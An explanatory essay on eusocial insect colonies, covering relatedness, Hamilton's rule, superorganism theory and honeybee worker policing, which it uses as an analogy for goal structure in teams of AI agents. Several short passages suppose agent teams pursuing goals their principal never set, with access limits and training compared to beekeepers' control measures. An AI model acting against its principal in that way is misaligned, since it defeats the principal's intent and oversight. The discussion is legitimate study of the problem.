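# Eusocial insect colonies as a model for goal structure in multi-agent AI systems

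## What an insect colony is, and why builders of AI agents look to it

Eusocial insects live in colonies where generations overlap, adults rear the young together, and some members reproduce while most of the others work. All ants and termites live this way, as do some bees and wasps. The entomologist Suzanne Batra introduced the word "eusocial" in 1966 for certain nesting bees, and Charles Michener and E. O. Wilson later extended it to social insects in general. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* (Olejarz, Allen and colleagues, 2015) puts the number of separate origins of eusociality at roughly 10 to 20, including that of the naked mole-rat.

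An insect colony finds food, builds a nest and defends it without any member directing the work, including the queen, who lays the eggs. Computer scientists have copied parts of this arrangement since the 1990s, and people who build groups of AI agents now draw on it again. But the members of most colonies have partly different interests, and biologists have studied for about sixty years where those interests diverge and why the colony usually functions anyway. Their research is relevant to a group's goal structure, meaning how the goals that individual agents act on relate to the goal the whole group serves.

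### Queens, workers and males

An ant colony contains one or more queens, many female workers and a few males, whose only role is to mate. The workers forage, build and nurse the brood, and in many species they can also reproduce. *Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers* (Turner, Bell-Roberts and colleagues, 2026) classifies 546 ant species by the offspring their workers are physically able to produce. Workers are completely sterile in 42% of the species, can produce only males in 47%, and can produce both sexes in the remaining 11%.

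Workers don't always reproduce when they can. Turner and colleagues found that in 95% of the ant species with data, workers produce no offspring in a normal colony with a queen. One reason is worker policing, in which workers eat each other's eggs or attack nestmates that try to breed.

*Origin, behaviour, and genetics of reproductive workers in an invasive ant* cites a count that seems to conflict with Turner and colleagues' count: workers produced males alongside a living queen in 69 of 90 species. The 90 species include bees and wasps, and all have workers with functional ovaries. The difference remains even if species with sterile workers are excluded from Turner and colleagues' sample, because fewer than one in ten of the remaining ant species would have worker-laid males. The two counts may use different thresholds for how much worker reproduction is enough to include a species, and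 Turner and colleagues inferred some of their entries from related species in the same genus. It is safe to conclude that workers in many species can still reproduce and that some do.

Ant workers seem to have stopped reproducing before they lost the ability to do so. In Turner and colleagues' reconstruction, which carries wide uncertainty, the ancestral worker could probably mate and lay both kinds of egg, but left no offspring while a queen was present. Lineages later evolved complete sterility about 17 times and lost it about 20 times.

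### Haplodiploidy and relatedness

A worker can lay a male egg without mating because of haplodiploidy, the way ants, bees and wasps (but not termites) determine sex. Fertilised eggs become females, which carry two sets of chromosomes, one from each parent. Unfertilised eggs become males, which have no father and carry a single set from the mother.

This produces unusual family ties. Relatedness is the chance, above the population average, that two individuals share a given gene by descent. Olejarz and colleagues derive its values by picking a gene at random in a worker and asking how likely a relative is to carry the same copy:

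- Her son receives half of her genes, so the value is 1/2.
- Her brother cannot share the half of her genes that came from her father. He has an even chance of sharing each gene that came from their mother. The value is (1/2 × 0) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 1/4.
- Her full sister shares the whole paternal half, because a father with one set of chromosomes puts all of it into every sperm. The maternal half again gives an even chance. The value is (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4.

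The sister value holds only if the queen mated with one male. If she mated with *n* males in equal shares, the average relatedness between her daughters is (2 + *n*)/(4*n*), which falls quickly as *n* increases.

| A worker's relatedness to | Queen mated once | Queen mated twice | Queen mated ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| her own son | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| an average sister | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/10 |
| a brother | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

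Biologists usually start from the singly mated queen because evidence suggests that, in the ancestors of the social bees, wasps and ants, a single female that had mated once founded each colony (Boomsma 2025, *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera*).

### Hamilton's rule, and what "end" means in biology

The British biologist William Hamilton worked out in the 1960s when natural selection would favour an animal that gives up some of its own reproduction to help another. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* states the condition in its usual notation as *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the reproduction the helper gives up, *b* is the extra reproduction the recipient gains, and *r* is the relatedness between them. A worker's alternatives are to raise siblings or her own offspring, so Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, weights each by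 her relatedness to them. Helping then spreads when *b* × *r*(siblings) > *c* × *r*(offspring).

Suppose a worker could raise four sons, or could spend the same effort on the queen's brood. Four sons at 1/2 each come to 2. If the queen mated once and the extra brood consists only of sisters, three are enough, since 3 × 3/4 = 2.25. If the brood is half sisters and half brothers, their average relatedness is 1/2, four siblings merely break even, and she needs a fifth. A brood of brothers alone would have to number nine. With a queen that mated ten times, the mixed brood averages only 0.275, and the worker needs eight. (The sums assume equal numbers of young queens and males in the population.)

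Hamilton suggested that the 3/4 figure explained why helping by females is so common in ants, bees and wasps. The difficulty with this "haplodiploidy hypothesis", as the example shows, is that a worker also rears brothers, whose low value cancels the high value of sisters. Favouring sisters does not simply solve this, because a surplus of females lowers the value of each one. Rautiala, Helanterä and Puurtinen (2019) argue in *Extended haplodiploidy hypothesis* that biologists dismissed the idea too early, because earlier calculations changed the sex ratio but held *c* fixed. In a stable population with three females to every male, an average female can expect only 4/3 offspring, against two when the sexes are equal, so she loses less by giving them up. By their calculations, for selection to favour helping, a female has to rear more than 4/3 siblings where sex determination is haplodiploid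 and more than two where it is not.

Relatedness is one of three terms in Hamilton's rule. Olejarz and colleagues modelled a colony where every son a worker lays takes the place of a son of the queen, so a sterile worker gives up a son, related to her by 1/2, for a brother, related by 1/4. A recessive gene for sterility can still spread in their model if it makes the colony productive enough. If the queen mates once and workers originally produced all the males, a colony with half its workers sterile has to raise over 20% more young queens and males than a colony with no sterile workers. The required gain shrinks as the queen's share of the males rises. Researchers also dispute how much Hamilton's rule explains. *The inclusive fitness controversy* points out that the rule's most general form holds for any trait under natural selection, even when *r* is zero. The rule is perhaps best read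 as an accounting method that predicts little until someone has measured *b* and *c*.

When biologists write that a colony has an end, they mean that natural selection has favoured behaviour with that effect. An ant need not calculate or want anything to behave this way, and the colony need not intend anything either. *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms* quotes a passage in which William Morton Wheeler, who proposed the term "superorganism" for insect colonies, could find no purpose in an ant colony beyond maintaining itself until it could produce other colonies like it. In this sense, the colony-level end is reproductive success.

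Bourke also uses "conflict" in a technical sense. Members of a group are in conflict over a trait when the value that would pass on the most copies of their genes differs from one member to another, whether or not they fight. For example, under a queen that has mated several times, each worker would pass on more copies of her genes if the colony raised her full sisters, rather than her half-sisters, as the next queens. Workers cannot effectively tell the two apart, so the conflict remains potential rather than actual.

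### From ant trails to agent teams

Computer scientists first took ideas about coordination from insects. A foraging ant leaves scent on the ground, other ants follow it and add their own, and the scent on good routes grows stronger without any ant signalling directly to another. Coordination through traces left in a shared environment is called stigmergy. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists algorithms based on such observations, including ant colony optimization (1996), which searches for short paths, AntNet (1998), which routes traffic through computer networks, and the artificial bee colony (2007), modelled on how honeybees forage and share information. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) places this work in a tradition that studies many simple agents and looks for group behaviour beyond the reasoning of any one of them.

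Most agents people now build run on large language models, programs that are trained on huge amounts of text and can write, plan and use software. These agents can also coordinate through stigmergy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares the pheromone trail to shared documents, code repositories and task queues, which one agent alters and another reads. *Instant Software Factories* (2026), which cites the social insects as a source of the idea, describes a developer giving a coding agent a single 1,400-word prompt that produces a group of scheduled agents. Some look for faults and post them on a shared board, others write fixes, and others review the fixes before they enter the product. The review step exists because teams with no central check can pass errors along.

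Fan and colleagues also note that insects react to a narrow range of stimuli and that a colony's strength lies in its numbers, whereas language agents interpret a task, break it into parts and negotiate in words. A paragraph of instructions is much easier to misread than a scent trail.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use "agent" only for systems that are relatively autonomous, self-sufficient and goal-directed, and note that the boundary is not always clear. A principal is the person, group or other entity an agent acts for. An agent team is several agents working on one task, usually for one principal.

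All the members of a team may be instances of a single model. Software is easy to copy, and Hammond and colleagues note that developers can spread the cost of training one system over millions of running instances. Carl Shulman took the idea further and wrote about superorganisms made of copied minds. The basic team in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) has one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. Each has its own role description, tools and conversation history. No agent can see another's reasoning, and they share information only through handoffs, messages and files in the shared workspace, so agents running on the same model can have quite different information.

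Teams can be much larger than nine. According to company figures collected in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 runs up to 300 sub-agents on one job, and Anthropic had sixteen instances of Claude build a C compiler together.

Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to scores for its behaviour, can give a team of agents a common goal by giving each agent the score of the group's result. This shared reward does not separate good contributions from bad ones. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a pair in which a "Thinker" proposes the reasoning and a "Solver" writes the answer. Under a shared reward, both get the same score even if one of them did little or made the answer worse. The paper proposes a method that estimates how the result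 would have changed without one agent's contribution and rewards that agent accordingly.

Agents can share a goal without sharing a reward. Srinivasan and colleagues build teams from models that a developer has already trained individually, and the teams get their common goal from written instructions. Zhang found no public statement on whether training for OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code had targeted coordination between agents.

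### Four questions about goal structure

Four questions bring out the goal structure of a group, and they apply to each of the eight cases that follow, five from insect colonies and three from artificial agents:

1. What does each individual respond to?
2. What end does the group serve?
3. What holds the individuals to that end?
4. Who, or what, set it?

An ant responds to a scent or a hungry larva, and an agent in Srinivasan and colleagues' system responds to tasks and messages as they arrive in its queue. These stimuli need not contain any information about the group's goal. Agents can also fail at a goal they all share because their habits differ. Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5, on different driving rules, one to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle and the other to the left. Both aimed to let the vehicle through, but together they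 failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the same model without the special training.

A group's goal has to be inferred from what the whole group does. For a colony, that goal is reproductive success. For a team of AI agents, it could be either the objective the principal wrote down or the result the team's behaviour brings about. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) raises the possibility that several simple AI systems could inadvertently form a larger agent whose goals differ from those of every member.

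An insect may work for its colony's goal because it is related to its nestmates, because other insects police it, because it cannot breed, or because it cannot tell which nestmates are its full sisters. An AI agent may work for its team's goal because of its training, its instructions, limits on its access, or review by other agents. Designers can also give two agents exactly the same goal, an option evolution rarely offers. Hammond and colleagues contrast such agents with two footballers, who both want their side to win but may each also want to be the one who scores the winner.

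Insects and machines differ most on the last question. An ant colony's goal is a result of which colonies left descendants. Nobody set it, so the colony can't fail to carry out anyone's wishes. An agent team has a principal, and its members can cooperate smoothly on something the principal never asked for.

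## When a colony can be treated as one agent with one goal

Describing a colony as having a goal is useful if it helps predict what the colony will do. Biologists have used such language for over a century, but they had no mathematical account of when it is justified until 2009. Its conditions are strict, and few real colonies fully meet them.

### From Wheeler's organism to a test

In *The Ant-Colony as an Organism* (1911), William Morton Wheeler argued that an ant colony is literally an organism, which he defined as a coordinated system of activities that feeds itself, reproduces, and protects itself and its offspring. The queen and the young winged males and females correspond to the germ line, the cells that give rise to the next generation, and the workers correspond to the rest of the body. A colony can also regrow lost parts. If a young colony loses all its workers, a queen with enough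 body fat will rear new ones, and if a colony loses its queen, a worker will often develop ovaries and begin to lay. Later biologists trace the word "superorganism" to this lecture, though Wheeler's own phrase in it is "true organism".

A colony's resemblance to a body does not show that natural selection has shaped the colony for the colony's benefit. Bison also move as a herd, but the evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner, quoted in *Team approach appears to work best for insect colonies* (2009), explains this by each animal pushing towards the middle, away from predators.

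Gardner and Grafen, in *Capturing the superorganism* (2009), proposed a way to tell the difference. They borrowed a device from economics, the optimisation program, which consists of an agent, the strategies open to it, and an objective function that scores each strategy. Here the agent is the group, its strategy is its phenotype (its form, physiology and behaviour), and the score is its expected reproductive success. Biologists call this the "group as maximising agent" analogy. Anyone can write down such a program for any group, and doing so does not imply that the group solves it. The justification comes from comparing the program with the equations for how gene frequencies change. Gardner and Grafen looked for six correspondences between them:

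1. If every group does as well as possible, selection changes no gene's frequency.
2. If every group does as well as possible, no rare new variant can spread.
3. If all groups fall short by the same amount, selection again changes nothing, because it has no differences to work on.
4. If all groups fall short by the same amount, at least one rare new variant would spread.
5. If some groups do better than others, each gene becomes more or less common according to how closely it goes together with group success.
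6. If selection is changing nothing and no new variant could spread, every group is doing as well as possible.

The first five let a biologist predict genetic change from the group's supposed goal. The sixth, conversely, lets a biologist infer from a stable population that its groups are well designed.

All six hold for clonal groups, whose members are genetically identical. All but the fourth and sixth hold for groups whose members differ genetically but have the same expected reproductive success because something represses competition between them. These two fail because a better group may need a particular mix of genotypes, and nothing guarantees that rare variants will end up together in that mix, so a population can remain stable even though its groups could do better. When members differ genetically and can compete, none hold.

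Gardner and Grafen cite the honeybee as a real case of nearly complete repression of competition within a group, since workers destroy almost all eggs laid by other workers. They add that this policing cannot be an adaptation of the group, because a group qualifies as an agent only once competition within it has been suppressed. The origin of policing therefore has to be explained by the interests of the individual workers who do it.

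### One queen and N sterile workers

The 2009 model had no castes, although Wheeler made the comparison because colonies have queens and workers. *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2025) added castes. "Obligate" means that an individual becomes a queen or a worker early in development and cannot switch.

Twyman and Gardner model a population of *M* colonies, each with one queen and *N* workers who never reproduce. A colony's phenotype determines its expected success, colonies do not interact, and generations do not overlap. Each individual has a score for the gene being studied. To get the colony's score, Twyman and Gardner weight each class of members by the share of genes in the distant future that will descend from that class. The queen's weight is 1 and the workers' is 0, so the colony's score equals the queen's.

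The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, then gives the effect of selection:

Δ*p* = Cov(*w*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the gene score of colony *i*, *w*ᵢ is that colony's expected reproductive success relative to the average, and Δ*p* is the change in the population's average score. The covariance is positive when colonies with more of the gene tend to leave more offspring.

Suppose that ten of twenty queens carry a gene that makes their colonies forage better, and that each carrier scores 1 and each other queen 0. The carriers' colonies have a relative success of 1.2 and the others 0.8. The average score before selection is 0.5. The carriers then produce 12 of every 20 offspring, which raises the average to 0.6. This increase of 0.1 equals the covariance between score and relative success.

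For groups in general, the equation has a second term that measures selection within groups. It is the average covariance between success and gene score among members of the same group. In Twyman and Gardner's colonies this term is zero because the queen has no competitor. Selection therefore acts only between colonies, and the optimisation program also scores whole colonies.

### Why the workers must be related to the queen

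Twyman and Gardner consider three possibilities for whose genes determine the colony's phenotype. Under queen control, the queen's genes alone determine it, and the workers are in effect an extension of her body. All six correspondences hold, for the same reason they hold for a single animal. They call this case a toy model and do not present it as realistic.

Under worker control, the workers' genes decide. This raises a difficulty, since workers leave no offspring and their genes can reach the next generation only as copies carried by the queen. Return to the twenty colonies, but let the foraging gene act in workers. In ten colonies the workers carry it, and those colonies again have a success of 1.2. Ten of the twenty queens carry it too, and the result depends on which ten:

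| Relatedness of workers to their queen | Carrier queens in the ten better colonies | Carrier queens in the ten worse colonies | Change in the gene's frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | +0.10 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 4 | +0.02 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the better colonies still leave more offspring, but those offspring are no more likely than others to carry the gene that made the colonies better, so the improvement is lost when the workers die. The fifth correspondence holds only trivially, since it correctly predicts no change. Selection favors the gene at any relatedness above zero. When relatedness is low, the gene spreads more slowly, and in a real population chance could outweigh so small an effect.

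Hamilton's rule leads to the same result. A sterile worker gives up no offspring by helping, so any positive relatedness to those she helps is enough for selection to favor helping, provided it increases their reproduction.

Under shared control, the genes of both the queen and the workers shape the colony, which combines the other two cases. All six correspondences hold, and selection can act on the workers' contribution only if the workers are related to the queen.

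Twyman and Gardner use the result to help explain why queens in many species mate with several males, even though obligate eusociality seems to have arisen only where queens mated once. Once workers are committed to their caste, high relatedness is no longer necessary, so queens that gain from more matings, for example by storing enough sperm for a larger workforce, can evolve to mate more. The model does not explain how committed castes first arose.

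To test whether a better variant could spread, Twyman and Gardner introduce whole colonies of the new type, as if they had migrated from elsewhere, whereas the 2009 paper introduced rare individuals. This is a generous assumption, because it takes for granted that the right combination of genes has already come together in one colony. Twyman and Gardner suggest that introducing whole groups might also restore the two correspondences that failed for groups with repressed competition.

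### How far real colonies fit

A single queen rarely has a complete monopoly on reproduction. Twyman and Gardner know of such monopolies only in some stingless bees and some ants. In many other species workers can lay male eggs, and ant colonies quite often have several queens. Either condition allows selection within the colony, and then all six correspondences fail.

The second term of the Price equation shows why. In a hypothetical example, a gene makes workers lay eggs when they should be foraging. Colonies with the gene are less productive, which contributes −0.02 to the change in its frequency. Within those colonies, carriers leave more offspring than their nestmates, and this second term contributes +0.05. The gene's frequency therefore rises by 0.03, and colonies get worse at reproducing. Looking only at the colony's goal would lead one to predict that the gene becomes rarer.

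Even sterile workers can be in conflict with the queen over how many males and females to raise, as Gardner and Grafen point out. A clonal group, by contrast, would count as a superorganism even if every member bred. Twyman and Gardner's model leaves out sex, age and haplodiploidy, and they warn that conflict over the sex ratio can make a colony perform worse even in areas where its members don't disagree.

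The idea is therefore useful in practice more often than the strict result implies. Gardner and Grafen note that the theory of individual adaptation also depends on an idealisation, because some genes get into more than half of an animal's eggs or sperm. Biologists still explain eyes and wings very well by what they do for the animal. Similarly, a honeybee colony can probably be treated as one agent when studying nest temperature or foraging. The approximation is worst for reproduction, where members have most to gain at each other's expense. Even so, Gardner and Grafen recommend individual adaptation as the safer default for explaining social behaviour.

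### The dispute over relatedness

Hamilton's rule is part of inclusive fitness theory, which credits an individual with its effects on the reproduction of all its relatives, itself included, each weighted by relatedness. In *The evolution of eusociality*, Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2010) argued that biologists should abandon the theory. They objected on mathematical grounds that it works only if selection is weak, individuals affect each other in pairs, their effects add up, and the population has a special structure. Many colony tasks don't fit the pairwise condition because they need more than two insects at once. Where the theory works, they said, it gives the same answer as ordinary natural selection and so adds nothing.

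Nowak and colleagues also doubted on biological grounds that close relatedness causes eusociality. Some 70,000 known species of parasitoid wasps and their relatives are haplodiploid, and none is eusocial. Clonal reproduction gives the highest possible relatedness, yet gall-making aphids are the only clonal animals known to have become eusocial. Nowak and colleagues thought the cause was a defensible nest within reach of food, and that close relatedness followed from daughters staying at home.

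The model in "The evolution of eusociality" (Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson, 2010) begins with a solitary insect and a mutation that makes some daughters stay and work. The mutation spreads only if helpers greatly increase the mother's egg-laying and survival while the colony is still small. Once the mutation is common, it is much easier to maintain. Workers in this model are "not independent agents" because their properties depend on the queen's genes and those in the sperm she has stored.

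In a reply published in *Nature* in 2011, more than 130 biologists argued that inclusive fitness theory needs none of those restrictive assumptions and is as general as the theory of natural selection itself. They also pointed to its successful predictions, including those about sex ratios and about workers policing one another.

The model of Nowak and colleagues cannot show whether relatedness matters, because relatedness does not vary in it. Every queen mates once, and every helper raises her mother's young. Their comparison of species is stronger evidence, but only against the view that high relatedness is sufficient for eusociality. High relatedness may still be necessary if obligate eusociality has arisen only where queens mated once. A defensible nest could then provide the large benefit that Hamilton's rule also requires.

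The disagreement over whether a colony is one agent is mostly about the workers. Nowak and colleagues also regard the colony as a superorganism, in a way close to Twyman and Gardner's queen control. But a worker gets half her genes from her father, and in many species she can lay her own eggs. A theory that treats her as an extension of the queen has trouble with the cases in which a colony stops acting as one agent.

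### A supercolony with almost no relatedness

The Argentine ant, a South American species that people have accidentally carried to other continents, lacks some of the conditions that usually occur together in a colony. Its workers are sterile, but its nests hold many queens, and ants move freely between nests across enormous areas. Giraud, Pedersen and Keller (2002), in *Evolution of supercolonies*, sampled ants at 33 sites along the coast of southern Europe. In more than 1,000 staged encounters, according to Science News' *European Union for Ants*, most ants from different places met peacefully, but certain pairings fought to the death. The researchers identified two supercolonies from this pattern. Moffett (2019) reports that the largest extends 6,000 km in Europe and 1,000 km in California, where it may contain a trillion ants.

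Pedersen, Krieger and colleagues (2006) report in *Native Supercolonies of Unrelated Individuals in the Invasive Argentine Ant* that relatedness between nestmates is effectively zero. By the reasoning above, this cooperation should not last. Sterility stops workers from competing with queens, but the many queens still compete with each other. *Genetic clusters and sex-biased gene flow in a unicolonial Formica ant*, a study of a species with a similar social system, states that if workers help unrelated individuals, selection should favour selfish females that develop into queens or produce males. A gene that turned more larvae into queens could spread through a supercolony even as the number of workers fell. Selection also cannot preserve good work by the workers if the queens they feed are no more likely than other queens to share their genes.

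Part of the answer is that relatedness is measured against a population average, so whether it is zero depends on the population chosen. Two ants from the same supercolony are unrelated when compared with the rest of that supercolony, but they can still be related when compared with a mixed population that includes neighboring rivals. *Supercolonial structure of invasive populations of the tawny crazy ant Nylanderia fulva* recommends measuring relatedness against local competitors for this reason.

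In South America, Argentine ants usually have such competitors close by. Pedersen and colleagues found that native supercolonies are only 25 to 500 metres across. If a selfish variant takes over one supercolony, neighbouring ones can displace that supercolony, and the variant disappears with it. This check must be much weaker in a supercolony that stretches from San Francisco to the Mexican border.

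The invasive supercolonies may therefore depend on behaviour that evolved under other conditions. The tawny crazy ant study raises the possibility that supercolonies are an evolutionary dead end, because they are scattered across the ant family tree and never occur in every population of a species. That pattern would make sense if such populations tend to die out, though no one has observed an Argentine ant supercolony break down from within. The current peace between nests is weak evidence that anything is maintaining it.

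### A united colony still does not serve the beekeeper

Gardner and Grafen describe the choice of objective function as "largely arbitrary". Treating a group as an agent does not require a particular goal, and they chose reproductive success because earlier writers on superorganisms had done so. A beekeeper could choose honey production instead, but the correspondences would then hold only if the colonies that gave the beekeeper the most honey also left the most descendants, which natural selection does not ensure.

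A colony can act as one agent and still harm its keeper's interests, as it does when it swarms. When a honeybee colony is thriving, the old queen may leave with a large share of the workers to start a new nest, while a daughter inherits the old one. Wheeler compared this to an organism reproducing by budding. Swarming is a success for the colony, but the beekeeper loses bees and often much of the season's honey. More unity among the bees would not prevent this loss, because they were already acting together and none had cheated another.

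Beekeepers try to prevent swarming by giving the colony more room, cutting out the cells in which new queens develop, or dividing the colony themselves. These measures block the behaviour without changing the bees' tendency to swarm, so a beekeeper who overlooks one queen cell can still lose the swarm.

Breeding gentle bees changes which colonies reproduce. Suppose half the colonies are gentle and that, without a breeder, they do slightly worse than fierce ones because robbers and predators get in, with a relative success of 0.9 against 1.1. A gene for gentleness then falls from 0.50 to 0.45 in a generation. If a breeder raises most new queens from gentle colonies, so that relative success becomes 1.5 for gentle colonies and 0.5 for fierce ones, the gene rises to 0.75 instead. The Price equation applies in both cases, but in the second the breeder determines much of *w*, the relative success.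 The method depends on the relatedness between workers and their queen, because the workers do the stinging but the breeder propagates the queen.

Breeding gentle bees also takes continuing effort. Queens mate in flight, often with males from other people's hives, so serious breeders use isolated mating sites or inseminate queens by hand. The breeder has to measure gentleness, perhaps by counting stings during an inspection, and the bees evolve towards whatever scores well on that measure. If the breeder stops selecting, natural selection takes over again.

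An outsider can take over a colony's labour without changing the workers. Wheeler described ant queens that enter the nest of another species and kill its queen, or cause the workers to kill her. The workers adopt the intruder and go on feeding larvae and maintaining the nest as before, but the larvae now belong to another species. The workers' responses to a queen and brood serve their own colony only when the queen and brood belong to it, as they normally do.

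AI agents that all share one objective can still act against what their principal wants, just as a unified colony can act against what its beekeeper wants. Limiting what the agents may access is like removing queen cells to prevent swarming, because it blocks the action but leaves the tendency in place. Training the agents on a score for the group's result is closer to breeding bees for gentleness, because it can change the tendency itself. The score has to measure what the principal wants, just as a count of stings has to measure the gentleness the beekeeper wants.

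## Honeybee workers that eat each other's eggs

Gardner and Grafen argue that policing cannot have begun as an adaptation of the whole colony. If they are right, a honeybee worker that eats a nestmate's egg must pass on more copies of her own genes by doing so. Biologists worked out how in the 1980s, a few years before an experiment showed that honeybees police each other.

### Why a worker gains by eating another worker's egg

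Honeybee workers cannot mate, but they can lay male eggs. In colonies with a queen, only about one male in a thousand is a worker's son, although one would expect workers to lay because they are more closely related to their own sons than to the queen's. In the lecture slides *Male Production*, Ratnieks explains how Kirk Visscher measured this with a recessive gene that makes bees pale. The queens he used had two copies of the gene and had mated with normal males, so all their sons were pale, while half of the workers' sons were dark. Every dark male therefore had a worker for a mother, and Visscher could screen thousands of males by eye.

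In species with small colonies, such as bumblebees, the queen often stops workers from breeding by eating their eggs or attacking them. A honeybee queen lives with up to 50,000 workers and cannot watch them all. But the workers can stop each other, and a larger colony has more workers to do this.

Whether a worker benefits from destroying another worker's egg depends on which male the colony raises instead. If it raises one of the queen's sons, she has exchanged a nephew for a brother. Her relatedness to a nephew is half her relatedness to his mother, who passes on half of her genes to each son. Ratnieks, Monnin and Foster (2001), in *Inclusive fitness theory*, give the value as 3/8 for a full sister's son and 1/8 for a half-sister's son. If the queen mated with *n* males and each fathered an equal share of the workers, then about 1/*n* of a worker's nestmates are full sisters and the rest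 are half-sisters. Her average relatedness to another worker's son is therefore:

(1/*n*)(3/8) + (1 − 1/*n*)(1/8) = 1/8 + 1/(4*n*)

Her relatedness to a brother is 1/4 however often the queen mates, so the two values are equal when *n* = 2.

| Number of fathers | Own son | Another worker's son | Brother | Which male a worker should prefer, after her own sons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 | another worker's son |
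| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | no preference |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 | the queen's son |

A honeybee queen mates with 10 to 20 males, so her workers pass on more of their genes by raising her sons than by raising each other's. A worker would pass on even more by raising her own sons. Selection therefore favours workers that both lay eggs and eat other workers' eggs.

According to *Evolution of worker policing* (Olejarz, Allen and colleagues, 2016), Christopher Starr first made this argument in 1984. Woyciechowski and Łomnicki supported it with a genetic model in 1987. In 1988, Francis Ratnieks modelled whether a rare gene for policing would spread through a population, and included the effect of policing on colony efficiency, meaning how many young queens and males a colony can raise. Policing that makes the colony more efficient can spread even when the queen mates once, while policing that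 makes it less efficient can fail to spread even when she mates three times. Ratnieks thought policing was more likely to raise efficiency than lower it, because workers already look after the cells and the brood, and eating an egg recovers some of the energy that went into it.

### The egg-transfer experiment

Ratnieks and Visscher (1989), in *Worker policing in the honeybee*, chose a species in which the theory clearly predicted policing. They took queen-laid eggs from colonies with a queen and worker-laid eggs from colonies that had lost theirs. They used forceps to move both kinds into neighbouring drone cells, the larger cells in which males develop. They then placed the comb in a separate colony, above a grid that let workers through but kept the queen out, so only workers could remove the eggs. They checked at intervals which eggs remained.

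Many of the worker-laid eggs had gone within an hour. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006), in *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, list the totals after 24 hours, from 24 trials in 20 colonies:

| | Eggs at the start | Eggs left after 24 hours | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker-laid | 1,340 | 9 | 0.7% |
| Queen-laid | 1,461 | 661 | 45.2% |

Comparing the survival rates of worker-laid and queen-laid eggs gives a measure of how effective policing is. A worker-laid egg was only 1.5% as likely to survive as a queen-laid egg, so policing was 98.5% effective.

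More than half of the queen-laid eggs also disappeared. Handling with forceps may have made some of them less acceptable to workers. If workers normally made this many mistakes, policing would do the colony considerable harm. Kärcher and Ratnieks (2014) examined these losses in *Killing and Replacing Queen-Laid Eggs* and concluded that policing does honeybees little harm, because new eggs replace the queen-laid eggs that workers kill.

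The experiment also used eggs from other colonies, half of them laid by workers with no queen, so it does not show how often workers lay under normal conditions. Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, used genetic markers to identify worker-laid eggs in colonies with a queen. Workers had laid about 7% of the male eggs, although only around one worker in 10,000 was laying. The drop from 7% of male eggs to roughly 0.1% of adult males implies that policing is about 98% effective, which closely matches the transfer experiment. Visscher describes a stalemate in which a few workers keep laying eggs and the others keep removing them.

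### How workers tell the eggs apart

Some of the best evidence about how workers recognise eggs comes from ants. In the Florida carpenter ant, an established queen's eggs are coated with waxy hydrocarbons that also cover her body, and worker-laid eggs lack several of these. Moore and Liebig (2010), in *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant*, cite an experiment in which researchers coated worker-laid eggs with a queen's hydrocarbons. Workers destroyed fewer of the coated eggs than of untreated ones, so they must recognise eggs at least partly by the coating.

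The compounds that matter are harder to identify. *Ant Queen Egg-Marking Signals* describes a test, in another ant species, of a single synthetic hydrocarbon typical of queen-laid eggs. Researchers rolled worker-laid eggs in it for three minutes, put them into laboratory colonies and colonies from the field, and watched for half an hour to see whether workers accepted them. The treatment made the eggs more acceptable in the laboratory colonies but not in the field colonies, which is why the paper's subtitle refers to "deceptive laboratory simplicity".

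Experience also affects which eggs ants accept. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* reports on queenless groups of carpenter ant workers that received queen-laid eggs, worker-laid eggs or no eggs for nine weeks. At the start, no more than 4% of worker-laid eggs survived for a day in any group. By the ninth week, 77% survived in groups given worker-laid eggs, compared with 24% in groups given queen-laid eggs and 18% in groups given none.

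The experiments show that honeybee workers can tell worker-laid eggs from queen-laid ones, but not how they do it. Ratnieks and Wenseleers (2008), in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, still listed this as an open question nearly twenty years after the transfer experiment. One suggestion was that the bees only remove dead or dying eggs, and that worker-laid eggs are more often defective. Ratnieks and Wenseleers reject this because honeybees do not remove dead queen-laid eggs and because queenless colonies usually raise large batches of workers' sons.

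Workers also treat the same eggs differently depending on the state of the colony. When a honeybee colony loses its queen and fails to raise another, its workers normally stop policing and rear a last batch of males before the colony dies out. *Worker policing persists in a hopelessly queenless honey bee colony* (Châline, Martin and Ratnieks) describes an exception, a colony that went on policing although 12.6% of its workers had active ovaries and were laying many eggs. There were no longer any queen's sons to favour, so policing only reduced the colony's last chance to reproduce. European hornet workers without a queen tolerate worker-laid eggs but reject queen-laid ones. Ratnieks and colleagues think this is because hornet colonies do not replace a lost queen, so a queen laying in such a nest is probably a parasite.

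### Does relatedness explain which species police?

Honeybees fit the relatedness argument, but they might police for another reason and happen to have many fathers per colony. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, therefore compared 16 ants, 20 bees and 14 wasps in which workers have ovaries. They collected genetic data on who had produced the males in colonies with a queen, and calculated how much more closely workers were related to each other's sons than to the queen's. With one queen per colony, the difference is (2*r* − 1)/4, where *r* is the relatedness among workers. If relatedness determines whether workers police, workers should produce a larger share of the males in species where this difference is larger.

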